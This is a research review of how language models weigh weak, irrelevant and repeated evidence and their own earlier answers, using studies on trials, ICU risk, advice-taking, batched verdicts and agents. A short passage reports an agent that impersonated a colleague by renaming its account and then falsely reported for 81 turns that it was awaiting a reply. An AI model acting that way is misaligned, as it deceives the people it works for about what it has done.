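Weak evidence for a claim can also make people judge it less likely. Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman reported this in 2011 and called it the weak evidence effect. In an example from Medical Xpress (2011), people estimated the chance that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Those who first read that the Senate had passed a bill offering buyers a $250 tax credit gave lower estimates than those who had not read about the bill, although a tax credit can only help sales.

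This comparison is between weak evidence and no evidence, whereas a dilution experiment adds weak or irrelevant evidence to strong evidence. Averaging could explain both results. If someone already thinks a claim is 70% likely and takes a weak supporting fact to suggest 55%, averaging the two brings their estimate below 70%.

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) propose in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* that the drop can be rational. A listener who knows that a speaker wants to persuade them can expect to hear the speaker's best argument. If that argument is weak, the speaker probably has nothing stronger.

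In the code review, suppose the estimate is 60% after the automated test. A colleague who wants to block the change then points out that its variable names are careless, which is 1.2 times as common in unsafe changes. On its own, this should raise the estimate to 64%. But suppose the colleague also searched for a working attack and would have reported one. If such a search succeeds for half of unsafe changes and never for safe ones, the colleague's silence about an attack has a likelihood ratio of 1/2. The full calculation is

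3/2 × 1.2 × 1/2 = 0.9

which is a probability of 47%. A program that listed every property of the code in a fixed order would give no such signal. To judge whether a drop is an error, a researcher therefore has to know who selected the evidence and what else they could have shown.

### Weak evidence in criminal trials

A recent study seems to show the same effect in language models but does not isolate it. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, split transcripts from London's Old Bailey court into pieces of evidence. Models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 received the evidence in three rounds and decided after each whether to convict. The evidence most favorable to conviction came first in one condition and last in the other.

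Conviction rates fell sharply when the models saw strong evidence first and weak evidence afterward, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule. Cheng and colleagues regard this as a violation of the rule, which it would be if the later evidence still favored guilt. But they ranked all the evidence in a case by how much it favored conviction, without removing the evidence for the defense, so many of the "weak" items could have been reasons to acquit.

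In one trial in their dataset, for example, George Gowens was accused in 1800 of knocking down Ann Griffiths and tearing a twenty-shilling note from her hand. Other witnesses said she had thrown half a brick at his head, and an officer testified that she had been too drunk to attend the first hearing. The jury acquitted him. A model that read the accusation first and the other testimony later should have become less willing to convict.

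The verdicts are also a coarse measure, since a small fall in credence can reverse a verdict and a large one can leave it unchanged.

Comparing the two orders is useful only in the final round, when both groups have seen all the evidence. In the first round, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases when the strongest prosecution evidence came first and in 22% when it came last, but a good judge would do roughly the same, having seen different evidence in each case. Cheng and colleagues say that the models tend to discount later evidence that contradicts a judgment they have already made, which would be inertia, the opposite of dilution.

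Researchers could use the dataset for a proper test by keeping only the cases in which the late evidence weakly supports the prosecution. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how strongly each piece of evidence supported each side. Human annotators then corrected these ratings, and their ratings correlated with Gemini's at about 0.6. Cheng and colleagues filtered cases in a similar way in another experiment, which tested whether models convict more often when the evidence forms a causal story.

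### Irrelevant text in a model's prompt

In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues showed that irrelevant context in arithmetic problems easily distracted the language models of the time. Their study measured accuracy, so it does not show how irrelevant context affects a model's credence. Current models are also far better at arithmetic.

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) also measured confidence. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science, trivia and mathematics questions, with or without a passage labeled as evidence. In the irrelevant condition, the passage belonged to a different question. The table shows the models' average stated confidence and their accuracy, in percent.

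| Model and questions | Confidence, no passage | Confidence, irrelevant passage | Accuracy, no passage | Accuracy, irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, science | 85.1 | 71.4 | 67.0 | 53.0 |
| GPT-3.5, trivia | 82.7 | 69.0 | 84.6 | 69.8 |
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 74.0 | 76.5 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o, science | 92.5 | 86.1 | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 91.5 | 87.8 | 94.0 | 93.5 |
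| GPT-4o, mathematics | 92.4 | 89.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 |

Confidence fell in five of the six comparisons. Kim and colleagues say this violates the principle that irrelevant evidence should change nothing. But the models were rating their own answers, which could also change. In an illustration of the method, a question about how animal cells produce energy comes with a passage about flat tires, and the answer becomes "tire" with a confidence of 10%. Because that rating applies to a new answer, it doesn't show that the model became less confident in the original one. For GPT-3.5 on science questions, confidence and accuracy both fell by 14 points, so the lower confidence reflected worse answers.

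The passages also replaced an empty prompt rather than being added to strong evidence, so this did not test dilution. In a condition that came closer, Kim and colleagues took a passage that supported the correct answer and added half as many sentences that contradicted it. On science questions, GPT-3.5's confidence barely changed, from 94.3% to 94.5%, and GPT-4o's fell only from 98.6% to 97.7%. Averaging would have predicted a larger drop. However, confidence this close to 100% has little room to show differences, and some reduction would have been appropriate because the passage now contradicted itself.

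Passages from the same field distracted the models more than passages from a different one. When science questions came with text from mathematics problems, confidence and accuracy stayed closer to their levels with no passage. Tetlock and Boettger had similarly predicted that dilution in people would disappear when a detail was too remote for anyone to connect with the judgment, such as storms on Jupiter in a description of a student. A test that uses obviously unrelated evidence may therefore miss the problem.

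Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, tested whether more than 20 models change a judgment only when new evidence is relevant. The models read short descriptions of two independent causes of the same effect, such as smoke and a low battery, which can both set off an alarm. If the alarm is ringing, learning that the battery is low should make smoke less likely, which researchers call explaining away. If nobody knows whether the alarm is ringing, learning that the battery is low should not change the likelihood of smoke.

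Most models ignored the other cause when it was irrelevant, but the 48 students in an earlier experiment did not. Most models also explained away more strongly than the students, whose estimates moved by only about 10 percentage points. The prompts did not state how common or how powerful the causes were, so no single amount of explaining away was correct.

Dettki and colleagues then inserted irrelevant text into the descriptions, either meaningless filler or a sentence from another topic. In many models, this weakened explaining away, so a relevant fact had less influence, and made the models more likely to let one cause affect their judgment of the other when it should not have. Asking the models to reason step by step largely restored explaining away, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost the same pattern of answers with and without the extra text. Among the undergraduates who expected an interview,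 by contrast, more thought came with more dilution. No people answered the prompts with inserted text, so the experiment does not show whether people or models resist this distraction better.

Other results also suggest that dilution is not universal, even in small models. Neutral additions to patient histories left Qwen3-8B's estimates unchanged in Zeng and Zhang's study, and irrelevant facts did not make the Qwen models in *DeltaLogic* abandon correct answers.

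### A direct test for models

A direct test would measure a model's credence in one fixed claim and change only the evidence. Suppose the claim starts at 50%, a strong item of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 6, and a weak item pointing the same way has a ratio of 1.5. The table compares the correct credences with those of two models. One averages the items, and the other overrates an item that appears alone, as Sanborn and colleagues' participants did.

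| What the model reads | Correct | Averaging | Overrating a lone item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong item | 86% | 86% | above 86% |
| Weak item | 60% | 60% | above 60% |
| Strong and irrelevant items | 86% | 68% | 86% |
| Strong and weak items | 90% | 73% | 90% |

The last row is the most informative because credence should rise there, but averaging would lower it. With an irrelevant item, credence should stay the same, but it would also stay the same if the model ignored everything after the strong item. A drop could still mean either that the model averages the items or that it overrated the strong one, so the researcher needs to know the correct credence for the strong item by itself.

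If the prompt stated the likelihood ratios, a model with reasoning would probably calculate the answer, as Gemma 4 31B did in ProteinWorld. The items of evidence should therefore be ordinary sentences, such as a test report and a remark about the programmer's schedule. The researcher can first present each item in a separate call to check that the model treats the weak one as support and the irrelevant one as neutral. The correct credences could come from the outcomes of many real cases.

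Adding an item of evidence also makes the prompt longer, and length alone might change the answer. One control is to add the same amount of text outside the evidence, for example as formatting instructions. If the model's credence falls equally in both versions, the extra length is the cause. If it falls only when the prompt presents the added text as evidence, the model is giving weight to irrelevant information.

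The competing explanations suggest further variations:

- Strong items should support the claim in half of the cases and oppose it in the other half. Dilution moves both toward the middle, while a general tendency to answer "unsafe" moves both the same way.
- Irrelevant details should include some that seem typical of the case and some that do not, because Peters and Rothbart found that typicality can reverse the effect.
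- Some prompts should say that a program listed every available fact, and others that an advocate chose them. A drop that occurs only with the advocate may be a reasonable inference about what the advocate left out.
- The items should arrive together in some trials and in separate messages in others. A drop that occurs only with separate messages suggests that the model is discounting its earlier judgment, which is partial replacement.

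## How a model's earlier answer changes its next one

When evidence arrives in separate messages, a model's input includes its earlier replies as well as the evidence, and the two tend to change together. If a patient keeps getting worse, the new measurements are worse and the model's last risk estimate was probably higher too. When the next estimate rises again, either could be the cause.

Researchers can separate the effect of the earlier answer from that of the evidence by editing the transcript, changing one while keeping the other fixed. In the code review, the transcript might contain the base rate, the test result, the reviewer's finding and the model's earlier answer of 60%. If a researcher changes that 60% to 20% or 90%, the correct final estimate is still 43%, because the transcript contains all the evidence and using the earlier answer too would count the test result twice. If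 the model's final estimate rises or falls with the edited number, the model is giving weight to the earlier answer itself.

This edit can't show whether a model replaces old evidence with new. A model that judges by the latest message alone outputs 33% whatever the earlier number was. A perfect Bayesian does too, so both pass. To detect replacement, a researcher has to change the old evidence.

### Two thousand intensive-care patients

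Zeng and Zhang ran both experiments on hospital records. They first made a comparison without any editing. They paired each of 1,000 intensive-care patients who later needed a ventilator with one who did not, matching them by sex, approximate age and type of unit. The model received snapshots of each patient's vital signs and laboratory results at 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours after admission. Each time, it estimated the risk that the patient would need invasive ventilation within the next 24 hours.

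For every snapshot after the first, the model answered once with only the patient's data and once with its assessment from the previous snapshot as well, which it had to keep or revise. That assessment included its risk estimate and the evidence it had listed for and against deterioration. Zeng and Zhang measured error as the distance between the estimate and what happened, counting ventilation as 100% and no ventilation as 0%. Seeing the earlier assessment increased the error in 46% of cases and reduced it in 30%, and the average error across 4,580 snapshots rose by 3.6 percentage points.

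Those figures are for Qwen3-8B, the main model, which answered without visible reasoning. Zeng and Zhang repeated the comparison with seven other models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and MedGemma families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The average error rose in all eight, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. It rose less in the larger Qwen and Mistral models than in the smaller ones, but slightly more in the larger MedGemma model. Qwen3-8B also predicted the use of drugs that raise blood pressure for a second group of 2,000 patients. Its error rose in 47% of cases and fell in 29%, almost the same split as in the first group.

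The earlier assessment also raised the model's estimates by 9.5 points on average, rather than only holding them in place, and that alone could account for the extra error. Half of the snapshots came from patients who never needed ventilation, so at most half preceded ventilation within 24 hours. Raising every estimate makes the estimates worse for patients who stay off the ventilator. If 31% of the outcomes were positive, a uniform rise of 9.5 points would increase the average error by 3.6 points, the full increase that Zeng and Zhang found. The model's ability to rank patients by risk, which a uniform rise would not affect, barely changed.

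Qwen3-8B was poor at predicting ventilation to begin with. Given one snapshot that preceded ventilation and one that did not, it rated the first as riskier only 54.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its mean squared error was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 50%. When predictions are this weak, a change in error doesn't reliably show whether the model handled the evidence well. The two controlled experiments are more informative because they compare the model's estimates with one another instead of with the outcome.

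### The same patient with a different earlier estimate

In the first controlled experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's data fixed and supplied an invented earlier risk estimate of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. They left the rest of the earlier assessment blank. Each ten-point increase in the supplied number raised the new estimate by about three points, and raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points. For the blood-pressure drugs, the same change raised the estimate by 24 points.

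This is a substantial weight for a bare number. If the new estimate went from 37% to 63%, for example, it would have moved about a quarter as far in log-odds as the supplied number did. The response was also erratic. In about 30% of the ventilation snapshots, raising the supplied number lowered the new estimate at least once.

A model can be right to rely somewhat on an earlier estimate, as it was when the 60% in the code review was the only remaining trace of a lost test report. Here, very little had been lost, since each snapshot covered the previous 24 hours and the last one came 24 hours after admission. The model could therefore always see data from the whole stay so far. But the data gave only the latest, lowest, highest and middle value of each measurement, so a real earlier assessment might preserve something about the order of events that these summaries leave out. Averaging two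 imperfect estimates of the same risk can also cancel some of their errors.

Neither argument justifies giving much weight to a number that comes without reasons. The model had no information showing that Zeng and Zhang had invented the number, so some influence would be understandable. But the assessment contained nothing else, and the measurements were available to the model.

### The same earlier estimate with different evidence

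In the second experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept the earlier assessment fixed and varied the new measurements. In the version with the largest changes, the patient's breathing rate changed by 14 breaths a minute, blood oxygen by 7 percentage points and the supply of extra oxygen by 4 litres a minute. Worse measurements raised the estimate in at least 97% of cases at every size of change, and better measurements lowered it in 87% to 92%. The largest worsening raised the estimate by 45 points, and the largest improvement lowered it by 26.

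Zeng and Zhang divide each change by the largest change possible in that direction, but this does not make the comparison neutral. Suppose a patient's risk is 20%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 raises it to 60%, which is half of the possible increase. Equally strong evidence in the other direction lowers it to 4%, which is 80% of the possible decrease. A perfect Bayesian would therefore seem to favour good news when the starting risk is low and bad news when it is high.

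This strengthens the result for patients in the lowest of four risk groups, where Qwen3-8B favoured bad news by 0.32 on the adjusted scale and a Bayesian would have favoured good news. In the three higher-risk groups, it favoured bad news by only 0.04 to 0.07, and a Bayesian might have shown part of that difference too.

But the good and bad news may not have been equally strong. Zeng and Zhang kept the measurements within physiological limits, so a patient's blood oxygen could fall from 97% to 90% but could rise only to 100%. That fall is alarming, whereas the rise means little for someone who was already breathing well. A doctor could reasonably react more to the fall, so the asymmetry is not clearly an error.

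Qwen3-8B's estimates did not change after the neutral additions, which stated that no new respiratory measurements were available. These additions contained no irrelevant facts, so the experiment does not test for dilution by irrelevant details.

### Instructions and a filter

Zeng and Zhang tried two changes to the prompt. In the first, they told the model to assess the current data before looking at its earlier assessment. In the second, they warned the model that the earlier assessment might be inaccurate, outdated or overconfident, and told it not to treat that assessment as evidence about the patient's current state. Both changes reduced the pull of the earlier estimate by only about 1.4 points. The first left the average error roughly unchanged. The warning increased it slightly, and raised the share of estimates that were less accurate than the independent ones by 4 points.

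The first instruction may have failed partly because the model could not write down a new estimate before turning to the old one. The reply format had room for only one risk estimate, and Zeng and Zhang had switched off visible reasoning. The warning has a more basic weakness. It applies equally to good and bad assessments, so the model still has to tell them apart.

Their other approach, Evidence-Validated Longitudinal Update (EVLU), works outside the model. It compares an estimate made from the data alone with one made with the earlier assessment in view, then checks the difference against changes in up to seven respiratory measurements. Each measurement that has clearly worsened adds one point, and each that has clearly improved subtracts one. EVLU keeps the second estimate only if the total is large enough and in the same direction as the difference.

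Suppose a model estimates 40% from the data alone and 55% when it also sees its earlier assessment. If the patient's blood oxygen has fallen by three percentage points and they need two more litres of oxygen a minute, the changes score +2 in total, so a filter that requires a score of +2 keeps the 55% estimate. If both measurements have improved, the filter goes back to 40%.

| Points required | Estimates that still used the earlier assessment | Share of accuracy changes that were for the worse |
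|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 60% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 47% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 42% |

The filter selects better revisions. When Zeng and Zhang kept the same number of revisions at random instead of by the two-point rule, about 60% of the accuracy changes were still for the worse. But even the revisions that passed the filter did not reduce the average error compared with the data alone. In this study, hiding the earlier assessment would have worked about as well as the filter, without requiring a second estimate.

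### Hiding the first answer

Whether hiding a model's earlier answer is generally a good idea depends on how the model responds to what comes next. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), using questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. Kumaran, Fleming, Markeeva and others later published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2026).

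The main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered each question and then received a second prompt. This prompt showed the model its first answer in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. It also included advice from another language model, which agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or had its answer blanked out. The adviser's stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100% across conditions. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could combine any advice with any accuracy. They asked all 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations.

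A model's developer can remove its first answer from the transcript, whereas a person can't deliberately forget one. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was shown. With the first answer shown, Gemma changed it only after opposing advice. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma switched 85% of the time with its answer hidden and 39% with it shown.

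Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a term from psychology for people's tendency to rate an option more highly because they chose it. Seeing its own answer made Gemma more confident even when the adviser's answer was blank. Its confidence was then 21 percentage points too high on average, whereas its confidence was almost exactly right when its first answer was hidden and it got no advice.

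Three further experiments narrow down the cause:

- Gemma does not just copy what it sees. The researchers asked which of two numbers was even and replaced the first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed this planted answer 75% of the time, but changed its real, correct answer only 9% of the time.
- The effect does not depend on having to recall facts from training. It was about as large when the cities were fictional and the prompt listed all their latitudes.
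- When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model, the effect disappeared. Gemma changed the answer 33% of the time when it could see it and 31% when it couldn't.

The last result is nearly the reverse of what Bayes' rule implies. Gemma's own answer comes from knowledge that it can use again, so seeing the answer should add little. An answer from a different model is partly independent and could be real evidence. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the prompt included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown but no such warning about Gemma's own answer.

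Kumaran and colleagues suggest that when a model can see its earlier answer, it uses that answer in place of the evidence behind it. They compare this with an experiment in which people made an either-or choice about the direction of moving dots and then estimated the exact direction. The estimates leaned towards the first choice. Treating a decision as settled saves people from having to remember every alternative, but a model that can still read the question needs this shortcut less.

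### Stubborn and easily moved

In the same experiment, Gemma also made an error in the opposite direction. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule required, and supporting advice moved it 1.1 times as far. For example, if Gemma is 75% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the likelihood ratio is 3/7 and its confidence should fall to 56%. Moving 2.58 times as far would take it down to 27%. If the adviser agrees, Gemma's confidence should rise to 88%, and moving 1.1 times as far would take it to 89%.

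Part of this difference comes from measuring in percentage points, since a confidence of 75% can fall further than it can rise. If Gemma overweighted all advice equally on the log-odds scale, a ratio of 2.58 for opposing advice in this example would imply a ratio of about 1.7 for supporting advice. The measured ratio of 1.1 is well below that, so Gemma did treat disagreement differently from agreement.

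Gemma's over-reaction is easier to see from the points at which it switched answers. It should switch when its confidence in its answer is lower than the accuracy of the adviser who disagrees.

| Accuracy of the opposing adviser | Correct to switch below a confidence of | Gemma usually switched below a confidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually abandoned an answer in which it had 70% confidence when an adviser who was right half the time disagreed, even though that disagreement should have changed nothing.

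A model can be both stubborn and easily moved because the two errors affect different terms of the update. The visible answer adds something that should not be there, and the opposing advice counts for too much:

final log-odds = first log-odds + bonus for a visible answer + exaggerated effect of the advice

Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model of this kind to data from a four-option trivia quiz, and it then predicted Gemma's behaviour on mathematics questions fairly well. The bonus was 1.35 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 3.9. Combining that bonus with the average over-reaction from the latitude questions roughly describes the case above, in which Gemma starts at 75%.

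| | First answer hidden | First answer shown | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 75% | 92% | 75% |
| Opposing advice, 70% accurate | 27% | 59% | 56% |

In the bottom row, the two errors nearly cancel when the answer is visible. Anyone who tested only that case would conclude that the model updates well. The measurements show the same pattern for both Gemma models, but not for GPT-4o. The next table shows how many percentage points the final confidence in the first answer was above or below the Bayesian value.

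| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | hidden | +0.1 | −7.9 | −15.4 |
| None | shown | +21.0 | +14.4 | +13.6 |
| Supporting | hidden | +5.1 | +2.7 | −1.5 |
| Supporting | shown | +9.0 | +6.9 | +4.7 |
| Opposing | hidden | −30.0 | −33.8 | −31.2 |
| Opposing | shown | +8.6 | +0.7 | −25.0 |

GPT-4o changed its answer after opposing advice almost as often when it could see its earlier answer (84%) as when it couldn't (88%). Its confidence also fell 15 points when its answer was hidden and it received no advice, so about half of its apparent over-reaction in the hidden condition may come from being asked a second time. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model whose token probabilities were not available, changed its answer in 43% of cases when the answer was hidden and 18% when it was shown. All of these models are much older than today's, and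 the balance between the two errors differed even among them.

Hiding the first answer removes only one of the errors. For the Gemma models, it would remove the bonus that was offsetting the over-reaction, and confidence after opposing advice would fall from roughly right to about 30 points too low. This did not arise in the intensive-care comparison, where the new information was a set of measurements and nobody disagreed with the model. How models respond to a user who keeps disagreeing is a separate question.

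The effect sizes in the two studies are hard to compare because Zeng and Zhang asked for a number, while Kumaran and colleagues used token probabilities, adjusted to match the model's accuracy. Kumaran's later finding that stated confidence reflects a model's readiness to stand by an answer may also apply to the risk estimates, although it concerned a model's ratings of its own answers.

### A run of verdicts on other things

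An earlier answer can also affect a judgment about something else. Companies that use language models to review code or moderate comments often put many items through one conversation because it is cheaper. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested whether the earlier verdicts in such a conversation change the next one. (The name stands for accumulated message effects on LLM judgments.)

Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each question came either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers of the same kind. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split, and Temkit had written them into the transcript as the model's own. The study used about 84,000 model calls.

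Temkit reports a shift of about five percentage points and describes it as a pull towards the earlier verdicts, with "no" having the stronger effect. The results show the opposite when all three kinds of history are measured on the same scale. The study's score is the change in the share of "no" answers after mostly negative or mixed histories, but the change in the share of "yes" answers after mostly positive ones.

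| Earlier verdicts | Change in the share of "yes" answers, compared with the item alone |
|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | +11.3 points |
| Evenly mixed | +10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +5.3 points |

Every kind of history made the models more lenient, by about nine points on average, and a run of rejections made them the most lenient. GPT-4.1 Nano gave the token "yes" a probability of 13% when it saw a piece of code alone, and every history that Temkit tested raised that probability. When asked ten times about the comment "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?", the same model called it inappropriate every time, but after ten mostly negative verdicts on other comments, it called it appropriate every time.

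Psychologists would call this a contrast effect, in which a borderline item looks better next to bad ones. The effect might be partly reasonable, because "ready for use" is a vague standard and the earlier verdicts in the transcript, which were all correct, gave the model some evidence of how strictly to apply it. A model that has just seen code with hardcoded passwords get a "no" may conclude that the question is about serious faults. Consistent with this explanation, fifty factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, also made two small models more lenient, but much less than fifty mixed verdicts did.

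However, a reasonable inference about the standard should grow firmer with more examples, and across the whole panel of models, five earlier verdicts had the same effect as fifty. In a test with two small models, five negative verdicts among 45 mixed ones also had about the same effect whether they came at the beginning, at the end or spread throughout. This test had little chance of finding a difference, though, because the mixed verdicts alone have nearly as much effect as negative ones.

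The shift was about three times as large for items on which a model had been undecided as for those it had always answered the same way. Overall, the majority verdict changed in 15% of comparisons, and in 29% of those about code. Some of these changes would have happened by chance, since the models answered each question only ten times per condition and the majority on a borderline item can easily change. Temkit recommends a separate conversation for each item when a wrong verdict would have serious consequences. That advice holds regardless of the direction in which earlier answers shift the verdict, as long as the company wants the judgment a model makes when it sees an item alone. If models are too strict in that setting, some examples with known verdicts could help.

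### Inertia, over-reaction or replacement

The response to invented risk estimates is the clearest case of inertia, though only a partial one. An unfounded number pulled the new estimate towards itself but did not fully determine it. The choice-supportive bias acts as inertia when the model receives opposing advice and keeps its answer. When it receives no advice, its rise in confidence means that it counted its own answer as new evidence, not that it updated too little. The contrast effect in *AMEL* fits none of these categories, because the earlier verdicts were about other items and the model had not yet judged the current one.

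Gemma over-reacted to opposing advice, but its prior still counted. When the adviser was 60% accurate, Gemma usually kept answers in which it had more than 92% confidence, whereas under replacement its initial confidence would have made no difference. At higher accuracies, with its answer hidden, it switched nearly every time. This is right when the adviser is never wrong, but when the adviser was 80% accurate, Gemma should have kept any answer in which it had more than 80% confidence. The result looks the same as replacement, but we can't tell from a switching rate so close to 100% whether the prior still had any weight.

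Strict replacement requires zero weight on the prior. Kawada and Kellis measured weights between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic, which is partial replacement. They also found something close to replacement, in a different form, on logic puzzles. Models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it used that answer in 93% to 100% of cases when someone suggested it. The check and the suggestion came in separate trials, so the models failed to apply a judgment they could have made, but they did not drop a verdict already in the transcript. Putting the verdict in the transcript before the suggestion would show whether a model still uses the suggested answer after rejecting it.

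## Agents that work over many steps

An agent is a model that works in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing its next step. A small error in one update can become large when an agent repeats it at every step. Suppose an agent keeps 80% of the log-odds from its earlier evidence each time new evidence arrives. After ten steps, the first finding has 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its original weight. If that finding was a working attack on the new code, with a likelihood ratio of 200, its effective likelihood ratio is now only about 1.8.

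Forgetting also limits how confident the agent can become. If an agent starts from even odds, twenty independent findings that each double the odds should bring them to about a million to one. The forgetful agent never retains more than five findings' worth of evidence (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5), so its odds stay below 32 to 1 however long it works.

The opposite error is to keep a first diagnosis and explain away whatever contradicts it. The table compares the forgetful agent with one that gives contrary findings only a fifth of their proper weight.

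| Situation | Correct | Forgetful agent | Entrenched agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finding with a ratio of 200 raises 50% to 99.5%, then ten irrelevant messages arrive | 99.5% | 64% | 99.5% |
| The agent holds a wrong diagnosis at 90%, then ten findings each halve its odds | 1% | 5% | 69% |

The forgetful agent loses correct conclusions but recovers quickly from wrong ones, while the entrenched agent keeps correct conclusions but is slow to recover from wrong ones. Some forgetting is right if the facts may have changed. An agent that can still read all its evidence could avoid both errors by using it to work out the answer again.

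### Contrary evidence that agents do not use

In failed runs, agents often have the evidence they need to correct themselves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

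In another reported case, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some software. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply.

These figures come only from failed runs, so they don't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general. An agent that notices its mistake often goes on to succeed, and its run is then left out. In addition, a single instance of Claude, itself a language model, annotated each transcript.

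Agents that ignore evidence can seem to be sticking to an earlier judgment when the cause is something else. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on simulated organisms, each with 20 genes and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The agents raised, lowered or blocked gene activity, observed the effects, named the fault and then proposed a repair. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but named the right fault in only 55% of them.

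In many organisms, a second fault could also explain the initial symptoms, but an experiment could distinguish it from the true fault. The agents ran such an experiment in 91% of the sessions with these organisms, usually long before they gave a diagnosis. They named the right fault in only 30% of the sessions where they had this evidence.

To find the reason, Gogleva and colleagues showed the models finished records of experiments. When the record came with two candidate faults and the result expected from each fault in every experiment, the models chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time. Without the expected results, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%. The models could find decisive evidence and revise their judgments, but they had trouble working out what results each fault would have produced, which they needed for the likelihoods in a Bayesian update.

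The same weakness made the models overrate uninformative evidence. When two possible faults would produce nearly the same result, the models recognised only 30% to 53% of the time that the result could not tell them apart. They usually picked the fault whose predicted result was slightly closer to the observed one.

An agent can also hold on to a wrong diagnosis by choosing tests that are unlikely to refute it. In *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026), agents chose actions that could help confirm their current hypothesis in about half of all turns. That share alone does not establish a bias, because the same actions may also have been able to refute the hypothesis. Repeating the run is not a reliable check, because a confidently wrong agent can reach the same answer as consistently as a correct one (*When Agents Commit Too Soon*, 2026).

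### Scoring every turn

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a benchmark that gives a model's judgment an exact score after each message. It uses a short list of hypotheses and evidence that either rules a hypothesis out or leaves it possible. The model lists the hypotheses that are still possible, and a program checks the list.

One task is to find the fault in a circuit with a battery, a switch and two resistors. Current in the main wire shows that the battery and switch work. If no current flows through the first resistor, either it has a break or the second resistor has a short circuit. A voltage across the first resistor then rules out the short circuit, leaving only the break. But if the model is later told that the voltage was actually zero, the short circuit becomes the only possibility, and the model has to bring back a fault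 it had ruled out.

In the other task, the model works out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. Both tasks test for three failures:

- Failed Update: a correction changes the right answer, and the model does not reach the new one.
- Failed Stay: further evidence is redundant, and the model's answer becomes wrong anyway.
- Failed Isolation: the model is right when it sees only the evidence, but wrong when the messages also contain irrelevant pressure, such as an appeal to authority.

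Xu and colleagues tried to reduce these failures with detailed instructions for tracking beliefs, and with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for overlap between its list and the correct one. The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's failure rates on the number rules.

| Method | Failed Stay | Failed Update | Failed Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 60% | 84% |
| Instructions | 49% | 69% | 81% |
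| Training on circuits | 31% | 34% | 42% |
| Training on number rules | 6% | 8% | 19% |

Training reduced the failure rates by an average of 70.9% across two models, both tasks and all three failures. Much of the skill transferred, since the average reduction was 86.5% on the task used in training and 55.2% on the other. Isolation improved even though the training examples contained no irrelevant pressure.

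A model fails an item if it goes wrong in any of three attempts, so a failure rate of 47% could mean that only about 19% of single attempts went wrong. Larger models also made errors. In a pilot test on number rules with irrelevant messages, the error rates of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus ranged from 20% to 47%.

Without training, the model made Failed Updates more often as the gap between a wrong reading and its correction grew. It sometimes left a supported hypothesis out of its list, yet ranked it first when asked to rank all the hypotheses.

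BeliefTrack tests whether a model keeps the right possibilities open, not whether it weighs moderate evidence correctly. It also treats appeals to authority as noise by definition, but a senior engineer's opinion about a code change is usually evidence. Xu and colleagues warn that a model that filters out too much could stop responding to legitimate feedback.

### When the old value should disappear

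Sometimes a task requires replacement. If a user moves a deadline from Friday to Monday, Friday should no longer count. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested models on such changes with the whole history still in the context. In a simple version of the test, 331 of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 wrong answers were old values of the right variable. Equally long prompts without changes were easy, so length was not the main problem.

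Mentioning an old value again made outdated answers much more common. In dialogues about a user's preferences, Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value 76% to 95% of the time when the previous preference came up again shortly before the question. Some of these answers were defensible, because a user who mentions an old preference may have gone back to it. When the mention made clear that the preference was a past one, the rate fell to 26%.

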